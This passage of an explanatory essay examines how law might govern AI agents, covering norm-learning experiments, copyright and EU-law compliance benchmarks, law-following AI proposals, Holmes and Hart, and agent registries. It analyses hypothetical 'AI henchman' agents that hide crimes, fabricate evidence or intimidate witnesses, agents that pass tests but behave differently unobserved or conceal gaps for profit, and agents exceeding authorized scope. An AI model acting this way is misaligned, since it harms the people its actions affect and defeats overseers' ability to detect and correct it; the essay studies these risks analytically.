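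Each group enforced one of the 48 arbitrary norms, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji in every message or using the made-up word "drendal" in place of "and". The newcomer received the others' reasoning if its last message complied. Otherwise it received only the words "No response." Over 50 questions, the newcomer went from watching the others to always taking part.

The simplest version of the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates. It seldom followed the norm and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly, well below its accuracy when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. Using Claude Sonnet, a far stronger model from Anthropic, made little difference.

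Wynn and colleagues then added a normative module, a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They built four versions and ran them on GPT-5 Nano, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and the larger Gemma 4 31B from Google.

The direct-edit module shows a model several past conversations and asks it to edit the draft to fit their patterns, without stating a rule. This module did best, with its messages following the norm 61% of the time on average. The infer-and-edit module first writes down the rule in a sentence or two and then edits the draft to match, so a wrong guess spoils every message that depends on it. Its messages followed the norm 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B.

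The theory-of-mind module keeps notes on the likely norm and each background agent's apparent beliefs, and revises them after every debate. In a smaller comparison on six norms with Qwen3 8B, its messages complied 20% of the time, against 2% for infer-and-edit. The contrastive module looks for differences between the background agents' messages and newcomer messages that got no reply. It learned some norms very well and others not at all. With Qwen3 8B, it included a star symbol 79% of the time when the group required one, but never included a star emoji when that was the norm.

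Averaged over the modules, Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 69% of the time, about twice as often as either smaller model. But these rates depend on both working out the norm and carrying it out. A model could know that the group wants the word "true" exactly twice and still miscount. Messages complied 61% of the time when the norm required only a small insertion, such as a symbol, and 17% of the time when it required a word an exact number of times.

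Miscounting can't explain every gap. With Qwen3 8B, the direct-edit module opened messages with the nonsense word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the group required it, but used "zorbax" only 2% of the time when the group required that instead. Wynn and colleagues suspect that how models split words into pieces, or which examples a module happened to see, mattered as much as the difficulty of the rule. Either way, the module had not learned a general method for reading norms.

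### Copying habits along with norms

Real groups also have habits that nobody enforces. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave individual background agents quirks, such as using a certain word, that had no effect on whether the others would talk to the newcomer. They measured over-imitation as the share of exchanges in which the newcomer copied any of these quirks.

Modules that followed the norm better also copied more quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. The theory-of-mind and contrastive modules, which attend to how the group reacts, copied quirks somewhat less. Even so, one theory-of-mind module correctly identified a required lightning bolt but also inferred that every message must contain a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish". In another case, the norm was a star symbol, but the contrastive module identified "velmish" instead.

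Some of this copying is only weak evidence of poor judgment. The direct-edit module is instructed to make the draft "consistent with the communication patterns observed", so a model that copies quirks is following its prompt. The contrastive module is instructed to find the minimal rule that explains who gets excluded, so its mistakes are better evidence of poor judgment. Copying everything is also a sensible precaution when it carries no penalty and the only response to a mistake is silence, with no explanation of what went wrong.

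To test that excuse, Wynn and colleagues gave the background agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or laying out the reasoning in twelve numbered steps. They also limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, so copying these habits would leave less room for anything else, and told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. A newcomer that could tell norms from habits would drop the habits and keep the norms. But accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply with nearly every module and model. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, lost more than half of each. The losses were worst where over-imitation had been highest, which supports the view that the modules had been copying indiscriminately.

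Young children also copy pointless actions, often because they take an adult's odd behavior to be a rule. But in a 2016 study by Stefanie Keupp and others, which Wynn and colleagues cite, preschoolers copied unnecessary actions less when copying had a material cost.

If a lamp supplier's agent copied habits as the modules did, it might wrap its lamps in blue paper because respected suppliers do. To save money, it might then drop the cool component and keep the paper.

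### Learning from other agents' penalties

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests much stronger models on a similar problem. The newcomer moves around a simulated café, bank or other public place in a community of six to ten agents, running errands such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. One of 50 arbitrary norms applies, such as leaving by the left door, queuing in a zigzag or moving only on even-numbered turns. When an agent breaks the norm, a red X that everyone can see appears on it.

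After 200 steps, the newcomer has to run new errands using whatever it has concluded about the norm. A run succeeds only if the newcomer finishes its errands without violating the norm, and Li and colleagues arranged the errands so that the shortest route always breaks it.

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24%. Smaller models almost never succeeded. Opus 5 reached 96% of its goals, so the errands themselves were easy. Its success rate fell only slightly, to 51%, in places it had not seen before, so the norms it learned carried over.

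Li and colleagues also told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, which raised its success rate from 44% to 91%. Failing to learn the norm therefore accounted for about 47 of the 56 percentage points by which it had fallen short of 100%.

Fifty people also took the test, with about four attempting each norm. The best scores for each norm averaged 88%, so a typical person would probably have scored lower. Li and colleagues use this figure mainly to confirm that the tasks can be solved.

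Li and colleagues' results qualify the finding about over-imitation. They took the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the background agents an extra habit that nobody penalized. The model still solved six of the eight perfectly and never mistook the habit for the norm. This may be because GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger than the models in Wynn and colleagues' modules, or because a red X is much easier to interpret than silence. Li and colleagues also chose norms the model found easy, so it may copy habits more when it is unsure of the rule.

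The more worrying result for law is that the models' beliefs about the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw another agent penalized, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol became convinced that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that contradicted this go unpunished, but revised its belief only when it was penalized itself. The human participants, by contrast, reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and committing violations themselves.

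Legal systems depend on people learning from what happens to others. A supplier that sees a competitor lose its customers over a hot component can learn to avoid that component without trying it. If 1,000 suppliers used agents that learned mostly from their own penalties, there might be 1,000 first offenses. GPT-5.6 Sol did well once it knew the norm, so operators could reduce that number by turning one agent's experience into a written rule for the others. But someone would first have to interpret the penalty correctly.

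Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some norms and tested it on different norms of the same type. Its success rate rose from zero to only 14% at best, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others. The researchers note that a larger model might respond differently to training.

### Reading contracts and customs

A low score in Wynn and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence about whether a leading model has learned that it must pay a court judgment. Most law is easier to learn than the norms they tested, because language models' training data already includes a great deal of it. A missing emoji harms nobody, so the newcomer could not use harm to people as a guide, as a lamp supplier's agent could. The newcomer was also a very small model by current standards, and the paper is still a preprint.

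The experiments are more relevant to the parts of law that depend on local practice, such as trade usage and what counts as reasonable care in a particular business. But the norm stayed the same throughout each run, so the results do not show how quickly an agent would notice that a trade had dropped a custom or adopted a new one.

Tests that use real contracts give better results. In Arbel and Hoffman's experiment, language models recovered 88% of the terms hidden from signed contracts and also did well on more than 100 other contracts of various kinds. To check whether the models were using the text of the particular deal or only recalling how such deals usually go, Arbel and Hoffman rewrote contracts so that they supported the opposite prediction, while leaving the market and the law unchanged. The models' predictions changed accordingly, and their accuracy fell when the contract was withheld.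 Even on unusual terms, where the models were weakest, they beat every group of human readers.

*Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared language models' answers with human judgments on yes-or-no questions about 138 items based on real insurance contracts. It concludes that training on large amounts of text is not enough to prepare a model to judge the ordinary meaning of legal language. Arbel and Hoffman cite other critics who argue that language models' legal judgments change with the wording of the question and the choice of model.

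These findings need not conflict, because predicting what two firms would have agreed is a different task from judging how an ordinary policyholder would understand a clause. In the lamp order, the supplier's agent has to both predict what the two firms would have agreed about components and judge what the retailer understood by "lamp".

### Breaking rules the agent already knows

Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026), in *Copyright-Bench*, tested whether agents notice a legal question that their instructions don't mention. They had agents based on 11 models choose pictures for web pages, merchandise and investor presentations from a pool of 200, half in the public domain and half belonging to a commercial picture library. They paired lawful and restricted pictures that looked alike, so the reliable way to tell them apart was to open each picture's information file. A suitable lawful picture was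 always available.

They varied the request in four ways and gave equivalent tasks to 176 people. The table shows how often people, the most compliant model and the least compliant model chose a restricted picture for a web page.

| | Ordinary request | Told to respect copyright | Told it was urgent | Told not to worry about licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 0% | 33% | 47% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38% | 11% | 40% | 20% |
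| Llama-4-Scout | 50% | 24% | 53% | 65% |

Half the pictures were restricted, so an agent choosing at random would break the law about half the time. Llama-4-Scout did no better than that on an ordinary request. Before anyone mentioned copyright, people were only slightly more careful than Claude 4.5 Opus. Once someone mentioned it, people almost stopped breaking the law. The models also improved, but none matched the people.

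The last column shows that all seven models whose developers keep them private broke the law less often when the user dismissed licensing than when the user said nothing about it. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even a dismissive one, may have prompted these models to check. The four models that anyone can download, such as Llama-4-Scout, broke the law more often when the user dismissed licensing, as people did.

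Hui and colleagues also read the reasoning agents gave in 100 violations. In about 45%, the agent never opened the information file. In about 25%, it opened the file and then lost track of the answer, or assumed the client had already bought the rights because the picture was in the project folder. The agent recognized the copyright problem and put the user's wishes first in only about 10%. The rest were miscellaneous errors, including references to files that did not exist. This was an exploratory reading of three models' records, and an agent's stated reasoning may not reveal why it acted.

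All of these models surely encountered copyright law in training, so few of the violations came from ignorance of the rule. Most happened because the model failed to recognize that the rule applied to the picture at hand. This is also a lack of normative competence, but it differs from the newcomer's failure to learn a norm from silence. A reminder greatly reduces the problem but, like a written term, covers only situations that somebody has thought of.

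Even giving an agent the text of the law sometimes makes little difference to how often it acts lawfully. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 600 ordinary office requests that an agent could carry out lawfully or unlawfully under European Union law, in areas such as data protection, consumer protection and discrimination. The models acted lawfully between 38% (Qwen3 14B) and 55% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the time, with GPT-4.1 at about 50%. Adding the relevant legal provisions to Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions and telling it to comply changed its score very little.

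Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its success, but "leave by the left door" is an exact instruction. An agent given a data protection provision must still decide whether the provision covers a particular request. Someone who gives an agent a statute may therefore also have to explain what it means for the job.

The low scores may also be partly due to the test itself. Lichkovski and colleagues discarded every run in which the model did not use the tool the task required, which left only about 30% of the runs in the worst-affected category. This filter may have excluded agents that declined to act because the action was unlawful. They wrote only 60 of the requests by hand and produced the rest as variations on them, which they say lowered the quality. The models date from 2025, so stronger ones may do better.

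This year's cases of agents acting outside their authorized scope, including the attack on Hugging Face, look more like failures to apply or follow a known rule than failures to learn one. Bans on breaking into other people's computers are written down almost everywhere, so agents don't have to infer them.

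## Whether governing agents by law presupposes partial alignment

An agent that knows that breaking into other people's computers is banned but does it anyway would not behave better if it got better at reading norms. It lacks the disposition to follow a norm it already knows, which partial alignment adds to competence. There is a fairly simple argument that law can govern only agents that are at least partly aligned.

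### The argument, step by step

1. Contracts and laws leave gaps, which people fill with unwritten terms.
2. An unwritten term can guide only an agent that can predict it.
3. Sanctions do not reach all the conduct that falls in the gaps.
4. An agent under law must therefore read norms, and must sometimes follow them when no sanction threatens.
5. An agent that does both is partly aligned.

Rules leave much wider gaps in some areas of law than in others. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, imagine an agent that blackmails a 16-year-old with faked pictures until he hands over $90,000 in cryptocurrency. One can recognize this as extortion without relying on custom or an implied term. For serious crimes the rule is usually clear, so the argument that governing agents by law presupposes partial alignment has to rest there on the limits of sanctions.

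The claim about unwritten terms shows that agents need competence, but it does not show that they need to be compliant. It also covers only law that guides the agent directly, and law can work through the supplier instead. After losing in court, the supplier may forbid its agent to change parts. Someone has to predict what the trade will object to, but that may be a person on the supplier's staff. The agent needs this ability only when it acts before anyone reviews its choice, though people usually use agents to avoid that review.

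Sanctions fail to prevent some misconduct because their effect depends on how likely a violation is to be proved, how likely the agent thinks the act is to be a violation, and how much the operator can pay. Skilled agents could make sanctions even less effective. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that serves its operator loyally and obeys the law only when that suits the operator's interests. Such an agent would be unlikely to inform on its operator in return for a lighter sentence, and it would not take the impulsive risks that often expose human criminals. Its memory might be erasable, and it might hide a crime from its operator so that the operator could plausibly deny knowing about it.

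Replacing a person with an agent can also remove an effective sanction. In another of their examples, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, and the prisoner permanently loses some of his sight. He can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, he has nobody to sue, because the statute covers only a "person", the state in the example is immune, and the medical staff believed the note. A legislature could close this gap by making the state liable, so this example supports the argument less than examples of undetectable conduct do.

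The argument that an agent must follow norms nobody enforces needs a further premise, that the violations sanctions miss do enough harm to matter. Human law survives even though many violations go unpunished. Suppose a lamp supplier's agent handles 500 orders a year and breaks an unwritten norm in one order out of 50. If sanctions miss half of those violations and each costs a customer $400, the missed harm comes to $2,000 a year, and few people would redesign an agent to prevent that.

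That figure depends on the agent's power and its task. Power determines how much harm one violation can do. A shopping agent with a $200 cap can waste at most $200, while one missed violation by the agent that runs the prison can blind someone. The task determines how many decisions fall in gaps. An agent that reorders the same lamps every month meets far fewer gaps than one that designs lamps. Copies of the agent also multiply the harm, although each supplier sees only its own $2,000.

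O'Keefe and colleagues limit their claim similarly. They think agents should rigorously follow the law in high-stakes settings such as government, but are unsure about other settings. They care most about the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and accept that an agent might sometimes do something that could turn out to be illegal.

The last step, from following norms without sanctions to being partly aligned, is true by definition, but "partly aligned" can be misleading. Like the sales manager who keeps the old component for her bonus, such an agent need not share anyone's values. It also isn't quite the agent that O'Keefe and colleagues want, which is aligned with law. If a new component made the lamps only slightly warm to the touch, a court would probably find no breach. An agent that followed only the law could then ship the lamps, while one that followed the trade's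 norms would hold them back if buyers objected to the warmth.

### Four kinds of agent

An agent may or may not be able to read norms, and it may or may not follow them when neither it nor its operator would face consequences for breaking them. The table shows what law can do with each combination.

| | Follows norms even without a sanction | Follows norms only to avoid a sanction |
|---|---|---|
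| Reads unwritten norms | Law can rely on general standards and implied terms, and mainly has to settle disagreements | Law can deter violations that someone can prove and the operator can pay for |
| Does not read unwritten norms | Law can give it exact rules and answer its questions | Law can penalize breaches of exact rules, restrict what it may do, and make its operator pay |

Suppose the supplier's agent could make ten changes that the contract doesn't mention, each saving $3,000. Six would bother nobody. The other four would each do $10,000 of damage to the retailer, and two of those four would be discovered and cost the supplier $30,000 each.

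An agent that reads norms and follows them makes the six harmless changes and saves $18,000. An agent that reads norms but has no motivation to follow them also makes the two harmful changes that nobody will discover, which saves $24,000 in total but does $20,000 of damage.

An ignorant agent that expects no penalties makes all ten changes. It does $40,000 of damage, twice as much as the competent but unmoved agent. But the supplier pays $60,000 in penalties to save $30,000, so it will quickly replace the agent or forbid it to change anything. The competent agent's operator sees only a profit and has no reason to intervene. After two such orders, that agent has done as much damage as the ignorant one, and it can continue indefinitely. An ignorant agent that has heard the average penalty is $6,000 per change makes none, which forgoes the six good ones but harms nobody.

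A willing agent that can't read norms would also make all ten changes, because it sees nothing wrong with them. Once someone tells it which four are harmful, it makes only the other six, even if nobody would catch it making all ten. A rule therefore affects this agent's behavior more than that of the competent but unmoved agent, which treats a rule only as information about the risk of a penalty. But as the tests on European law showed, the willing agent may still need someone to explain how a rule applies to its task.

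So teaching an agent to read norms makes it safer only if the agent is disposed to follow them or sanctions are strong.

### Holmes's bad man and Hart's officials

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., then a judge in Massachusetts, described someone much like the competent but unmoved agent. He wrote that anyone who wants to know only the law should take the viewpoint of a "bad man", who cares about it only because it lets him predict what will happen to him. Holmes used this viewpoint to separate legal questions from moral ones, not to recommend the bad man's attitude. For the same purpose, he treated law as a prediction of what courts will do.

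Law can deal with Holmes's bad man fairly well. He must be good at prediction, and he performs a contract if he expects to pay more in damages than he would gain from a breach. Holmes described the duty to keep a contract as a prediction that you will pay damages if you don't. An agent like this would treat the damages for breaking the ban on hot components as a price. If those damages covered the retailer's whole loss and the retailer could always prove its case, the retailer would have little reason to complain.

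Governing Holmes's bad man through penalties relies on him paying when he loses. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the legal scholar David Luban, who distinguishes him from a "very bad man" who breaks the contract, refuses to pay and obstructs attempts to collect. They say their AI henchman is closer to the very bad man. It might fabricate evidence, hide its operator's assets or intimidate a witness if the expected gain were large enough. A larger penalty would then also give it more reason to defeat the process that imposes it.

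The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought Holmes's account was incomplete because a judge can't decide a case by predicting her own decision. She treats the rule as her reason for deciding. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart therefore distinguished obeying a rule from accepting it. People obey a rule when they do what it requires for any reason, including fear. They accept it when they treat it as a standard for their own conduct and for criticizing other people's. Acceptance, which Hart called the internal point of view, doesn't require them to think the rule is morally good.

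Hart argued that a legal system can exist if two conditions are met. Ordinary people must generally obey its rules, whatever their motives. Officials must accept the rules that determine what counts as valid law and treat them as common standards for their work. He thought a society in which only officials accepted the rules might be deplorably sheeplike but could still have law.

On Hart's account, law presupposes more of some AI agents than of others. An agent that buys lamps takes the place of an ordinary person, so it may obey the law only because its operator would pay for a breach. An agent that decides who receives public benefits or whom to prosecute takes the place of an official, and a legal system whose officials were all bad men would not meet Hart's second condition. O'Keefe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on practical grounds. A would-be dictator depends on officials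 who may refuse an order, whereas AI henchmen would refuse only to protect the leader from trouble.

Hart's account requires less of ordinary people than some later work does. In Hadfield and Weingast's model of law without a state, buyers must also help punish sellers who cheat others. These buyers act from self-interest, so they need not accept the rules in Hart's sense, but they must do more than obey. Hart's condition of general obedience applies to a population as a whole, so a legal system can tolerate some bad men. But nobody knows how many, and companies may deploy agents in very large numbers.

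### Building agents to follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents doing high-stakes work should follow the law even when they face no threat of sanctions, and they want legislation to require this. An agent would remain loyal to its operator but refuse to break the law on the operator's behalf. The law would impose duties directly on agents without giving them rights, which Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, describes as the proposal's central innovation.

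They start from the fact that AI agents are artifacts. The law has to take people largely as they are and threaten them with consequences, but it can require a machine to have a particular design, much as a speed bump slows cars without a police officer. They argue that the law already treats other artificial actors this way. States grant charters only to corporations with lawful purposes and can dissolve those that repeatedly break the law. Directors who deliberately make a company break the law violate their duties to it. Human agents have no duty to obey an employer's unlawful instructions, and the rules governing employment developed on the assumption that employees could refuse.

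They also doubt that the market will produce such agents without a legal requirement, and suspect that many ordinary customers wouldn't mind if their agents cut a few legal corners. Operators who want the law broken would find agents that refuse to break it less useful, so they would buy ones that are willing.

O'Keefe and colleagues object to the alternative of giving agents good values because developers would then be choosing the values for everyone, whereas elected legislatures make laws. Unlike ethics, law also has agreed sources, such as statutes and court decisions, and procedures for settling disputes about what it means.

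One proposal is to judge some violations by conduct alone, which avoids disputes about whether a machine can have intentions. An agent would comply with a ban on deceptive business statements if it never made false or misleading statements to obtain someone's property, whatever its internal states. This also avoids the question of whether a machine can really accept a rule, because for legal purposes the agent would only need to act reliably like someone who does.

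That reliability is hard to achieve and to check. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods give no strong guarantee that an agent will follow any particular set of constraints. In some settings, they would require operators to demonstrate that an agent follows the law before deploying it. But compliance matters most when nobody would discover a violation, and agents are observed during tests. An agent that predicts detection well could pass the test and still be a henchman afterward, unless it couldn't tell the test from real work. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on the proposal's research agenda, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

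### Governing agents that are not aligned

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein take nearly the opposite approach in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They assume that developers may fail to align powerful AI systems and ask what law could do in that case. If such a system has no legal rights, it has little to lose, and people have every reason to switch it off when its goals conflict with theirs. Each side may then do better by disabling the other first, even though both would prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. Each side could then gain from many small trades, and would lose all future trades by attacking.

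This is the best case for governing agents by incentives alone. It doesn't require solving an unsolved technical problem, and law has long kept the peace between people who don't share goals. On this view, agents don't need a disposition to comply in order to behave well where no sanction applies, because an agent that gains enough from trade has a reason to behave whatever its character.

Relying on gains from trade does not remove the need for competence, since an agent must know what would end the trade. It also assumes that the agent wants something that property can buy. The incentive works only while future trade is worth more to the agent than what it could take by force or fraud, which is probably true of an agent that sells lamps but may not be true of one that could seize the lamp factory. The approach is therefore least reliable for the most powerful agents, whose unsanctioned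 conduct matters most. It also fails to deter small violations that the other side doesn't discover, because these don't threaten the relationship.

The domestication view holds that human societies have already dealt with a similar problem in governing domestic animals. Dogs herd sheep, guide blind people and work for the police, although they don't understand the point of the rules they follow. People bred and trained them to live by those rules, and owners answer for the damage their dogs do. If an owner can't keep a dangerous animal safely, the law may forbid keeping it. On this view, attempts to build moral machines either aim for the human ability to question and revise rules, which machines lack, or settle for the different ability to apply them. The view holds that people should instead train AI agents to behave, remain responsible for them, and keep them out of decisions that need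 real moral judgment.

The comparison is useful because it shows that compliance doesn't require moral understanding. A well-trained dog leaves the postman alone even when its owner is out. But domestication then produces something close to partial alignment, so the comparison is poor evidence that law can govern agents without it. Dogs also don't read contracts or work out which violations will go unpunished. The comparison is therefore much more apt for an agent that can't read norms than for one that reads them well but isn't moved to follow them.

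O'Keefe and colleagues agree that animals can't break the law, and they find the old practice of putting animals on trial baffling. But they think the law should impose duties on AI agents, because AI agents can understand laws and reason about them. The domestication view holds that only those who can reflect on rules and change them can bear duties. A court that only wants the next shipment of lamps to be safe doesn't need to resolve this disagreement, as long as someone has to pay if the lamps are unsafe.

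### When agents outthink the people who govern them

These positions all assume that people can tell, at least afterward, how an agent behaved. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar mental abilities. The paper mostly considers a superintelligent AI system with limited authority over people, but Rost extends part of the argument to systems that people oversee.

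Rost divides accountability into three parts: seeing what an institution does, making it justify its conduct, and imposing consequences. With a human institution, one part can make up for another. A central bank may be opaque, but legislators can question its governor and appoint a different one. If an AI system is far more capable than its overseers, all three parts weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance for themselves. Imposing consequences also requires that the system can't evade them.

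Rost also separates reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw it. Better tools may solve the first problem. A lamp supplier's agent poses at most that first problem, because an engineer can still open the lamp. Governing such an agent by law requires only someone who can check the result, who need not be as intelligent as the agent.

If Rost is right about very capable agents, sanctions will miss a growing share of their conduct as their abilities increase, which strengthens the case for requiring partial alignment. But the same increase in ability makes it harder to find out whether an agent is partly aligned. Other AI systems might help with the checking. O'Keefe and colleagues note proposals to use trusted systems to monitor untrusted ones, but then the monitors have to be trustworthy.

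### Whether aligned agents make law redundant

One objection is that the argument is circular, because if law can govern only agents that already follow norms, it seems to govern only agents that don't need it. A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, an early online post about the idea, argued that an AI system that followed human preferences would obey any law that was obviously good in all circumstances, even if no one had built it to follow laws.

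One reply is that good intentions don't settle what to do. A kind driver still needs a rule about which side of the road to drive on. Two honest agents may disagree about whether a lamp that runs slightly warmer than the one they agreed on satisfies the contract, and a court can give them an answer that both will use next time. Few laws are obviously good in all circumstances, and people and agents need the rest settled in advance. An agent may also follow its operator's preferences perfectly and harm everyone else, because those preferences can differ from the public's.

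O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents that follow the law to need less policing, which would save public money and give officials fewer reasons to look into people's private affairs. They quote James Madison's remark that "If men were angels, no government would be necessary" and answer that these agents would be only somewhat more angelic than many people. Law is open to interpretation, so the agents would still break it occasionally, and somebody would have to investigate.

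A more troubling version of the objection is that law seems to arrive too late to help control AI agents if it works only on those that developers have already partly aligned. But law can act on developers and operators before it acts on agents. Traffic law presupposes drivers who can see the road and know the signs, and the state ensures this by requiring a driving test. Similarly, the state could require evidence of an agent's dispositions before anyone deployed it in a prison, and make operators liable if it turned out to be a henchman. This answers the objection only to the extent that the tests work, and it is much harder to observe how an agent behaves when it expects to escape detection than to watch a learner drive.

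### Keeping agents out of the gaps

Another objection is that people could avoid the problem by giving agents only fully specified tasks, or by having them ask a human about anything their instructions don't cover. For some work this is clearly right. If an agent may buy only from an approved list, its disposition hardly matters, because there are no gaps for it to exploit.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider a version of this for government, which they call "just say no". They are skeptical of it but don't rule it out. A ban would deny citizens better public services. Governments may need AI systems to supervise other AI systems that people can't evaluate unaided. Rival states may also adopt agents, which would put pressure on governments to do the same. Despite these drawbacks, avoiding agents may be justified where their mistakes could kill people.

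Sending gaps to a human saves money only if the agents can recognize questions they aren't allowed to answer. Suppose a large retailer's agents make 10,000 decisions a week and 200 of them fall in gaps. If a person needs five minutes for each, the work takes about 17 hours a week. If the agents notice only half of the gaps, they silently decide the other 100 cases themselves. If they flag every decision that might conceivably fall in a gap, say 2,000 of them, the work takes about 167 hours a week, or the full-time labor of four people. Recognizing a gap takes less skill than knowing how to resolve it, but many agents in the copyright test couldn't do it.

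It also takes some willingness to ask. The competent but unmoved agent recognizes the gap and expects a human to forbid the hot component, so it has a $3,000 incentive to keep quiet. An operator can remove that choice by making the ordering system require a person's approval before the agent can change a part. This doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but the operator has to know in advance which kinds of change to block.

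Waiting for a human can also have consequences. An agent that runs a prison pharmacy may be right to doubt a note that stops a prisoner's medicine. But if the note is forged, and the agent refers the question to a doctor who is away until Monday and withholds the medicine until then, the prisoner goes without it, as the forger intended.

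## Registering and identifying AI agents

A court can order an operator to pay for scorched shelves, or to stop its agent from changing parts, only if someone can identify the operator. A retailer that bought lamps from a human sales manager can look up the manager's company, but one that accepted an offer from an unfamiliar software agent may have only an email address and a payment account. Agent registration would require operators to record their agents with an authority, usually with a named accountable party, before those agents may transact.

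### What registration does in law

Governments have long required people to identify themselves, their property or their goods to an official body before taking part in some activity. Hadfield gives the example of the Qin dynasty in China, which imposed surnames on its population from the fourth century BCE, when states needed to know whom to tax. Hadfield and Koh describe ancient Athens, where a man had to be registered in his father's village unit to be a citizen, and only citizens could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. The political scientist James Scott called the result legibility, meaning that a state can see whom and what it governs.

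Modern registers have many other uses. Every car has an identification number. In the US, companies register securities offerings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the stock markets. A lawyer or doctor who violates professional standards can lose their registration and with it the right to practice.

For companies, registration matters most when somebody sues them. A lawsuit requires a named defendant, a court with jurisdiction over that defendant, and an address for the legal papers. A company's registration gives the name and address of someone authorized to receive the papers, so the plaintiff doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield therefore treats registration as a precondition of enforcement, because a retailer that can't start a case can't use contract law.

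AI agents have no such register in the US. The lack of one mattered little while users had to supervise every purchase. In mid-2025, for example, OpenAI's agent Operator could not buy groceries until the user had entered a name and card details. Hadfield contrasts this with a test for advanced agents proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. An agent that passed might sign supply contracts, arrange insurance and hire people, and the other parties might not learn who had instructed it.

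### How an agent registry would work

The identifier that Hadfield and colleagues compare to a number plate is one of the more concrete designs. The lamp supplier would register its agent with a third-party registry and disclose its own identity to the registry. The agent would receive an identifier tied to the supplier that didn't reveal the supplier's name. The registry could also record the model the agent runs on, the tests that model has undergone, the firm the agent acts for, what the agent may do and who approved that. The supplier's entry might record permission for the agent to sell lamps in orders of up to $50,000.

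Each counterparty would decide how much to check. A retailer might check nothing for a $10 purchase, but for a $20,000 one it might confirm that the agent's identifier exists, and before signing a long supply agreement it might ask for the agent's profile. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data and release it only through legal process, for instance after a lamp burned down a shop.

Hadfield would make it compulsory to check that an agent is registered. Employers already face penalties if they fail to check that a new employee may work in the country, and banks face them if they open an account for an unregistered business. She first applied this idea to AI in 2023, when she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a registry of the most advanced AI models, with penalties for businesses that bought access to an unregistered one. A similar duty for agents would make every buyer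 and seller help enforce the rule, so the state would need fewer inspectors.

Compulsory checks would also give the authority an "off-switch". If the authority suspended the supplier's agent, retailers would have to refuse to deal with the agent, and it would stop earning money for the supplier. The agent would keep running, and could still do anything that doesn't require another party's cooperation. Suspension would also have no effect until somebody checked, so a retailer that checked only when it signed a three-year agreement would go on accepting lamps. Hadfield suggests that a buyer of AI services might need to verify a model's registration every time it uses the model. Legislators would still have to decide what happens to lamps already in transit when the agent is suspended.

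The registry also has to record who is accountable for each agent. Hadfield leaves it to governments to decide whether that is the user who deployed the agent or the developer of the underlying model. If governments made agents legal persons, the registry would have to record each agent's own assets as well. Liability law would still have to determine how much a registered supplier owes when its agent makes a mistake.

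Registries also make mistakes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that operators of agent registries be as accountable as registrars of land titles. In several countries, the state compensates people who lose property through an error in the land register. A supplier would want similar compensation if an agent registry suspended its agent by mistake, as would a retailer that relied on an entry the registry should have removed.

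### Schemes and their status

Chan and other researchers have proposed identifiers that show that an AI agent took part in an activity, along with logs of what agents do. Blycha and colleagues think this isn't enough, because such an identifier doesn't show who is accountable for the agent. In their design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, the operator registers each agent together with machine-readable documents that set out its authority. Before the agent acts, separate software compares the act with those documents, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a responsible person.

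For the lamps, the software would allow the hot component if the supplier's document let the agent change parts to save money. If the document covered only prices and delivery dates, the software should treat the change as outside the agent's authority and ask a person. The design dates from November 2026, and its designers are still running simulations to find out how much harm it prevents. The company Nooriam developed the protocols the design uses and stands to gain if governments adopt them.

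In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes a voluntary registration scheme with three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records details such as the agent's function and the responsible deployer, and gives deployers legal protections. Full registration also requires a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and an agreed way of resolving disputes. Werbach expects the records to let insurers price the risk, so the scheme could sustain itself without government mandates. But a court or legislature would presumably have to grant the legal protections, and operators who planned to cheat would have little reason to post a bond.

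US Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), released as a draft in June, would have the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, run a register of companies that provide agents to consumers. Online platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to give agents from registered providers access on the same terms as their users. A provider could register by attesting that it met the terms, and the Commission or a certification body would evaluate the registration within 180 days. The Commission could deregister a provider whose agents violated their duties.

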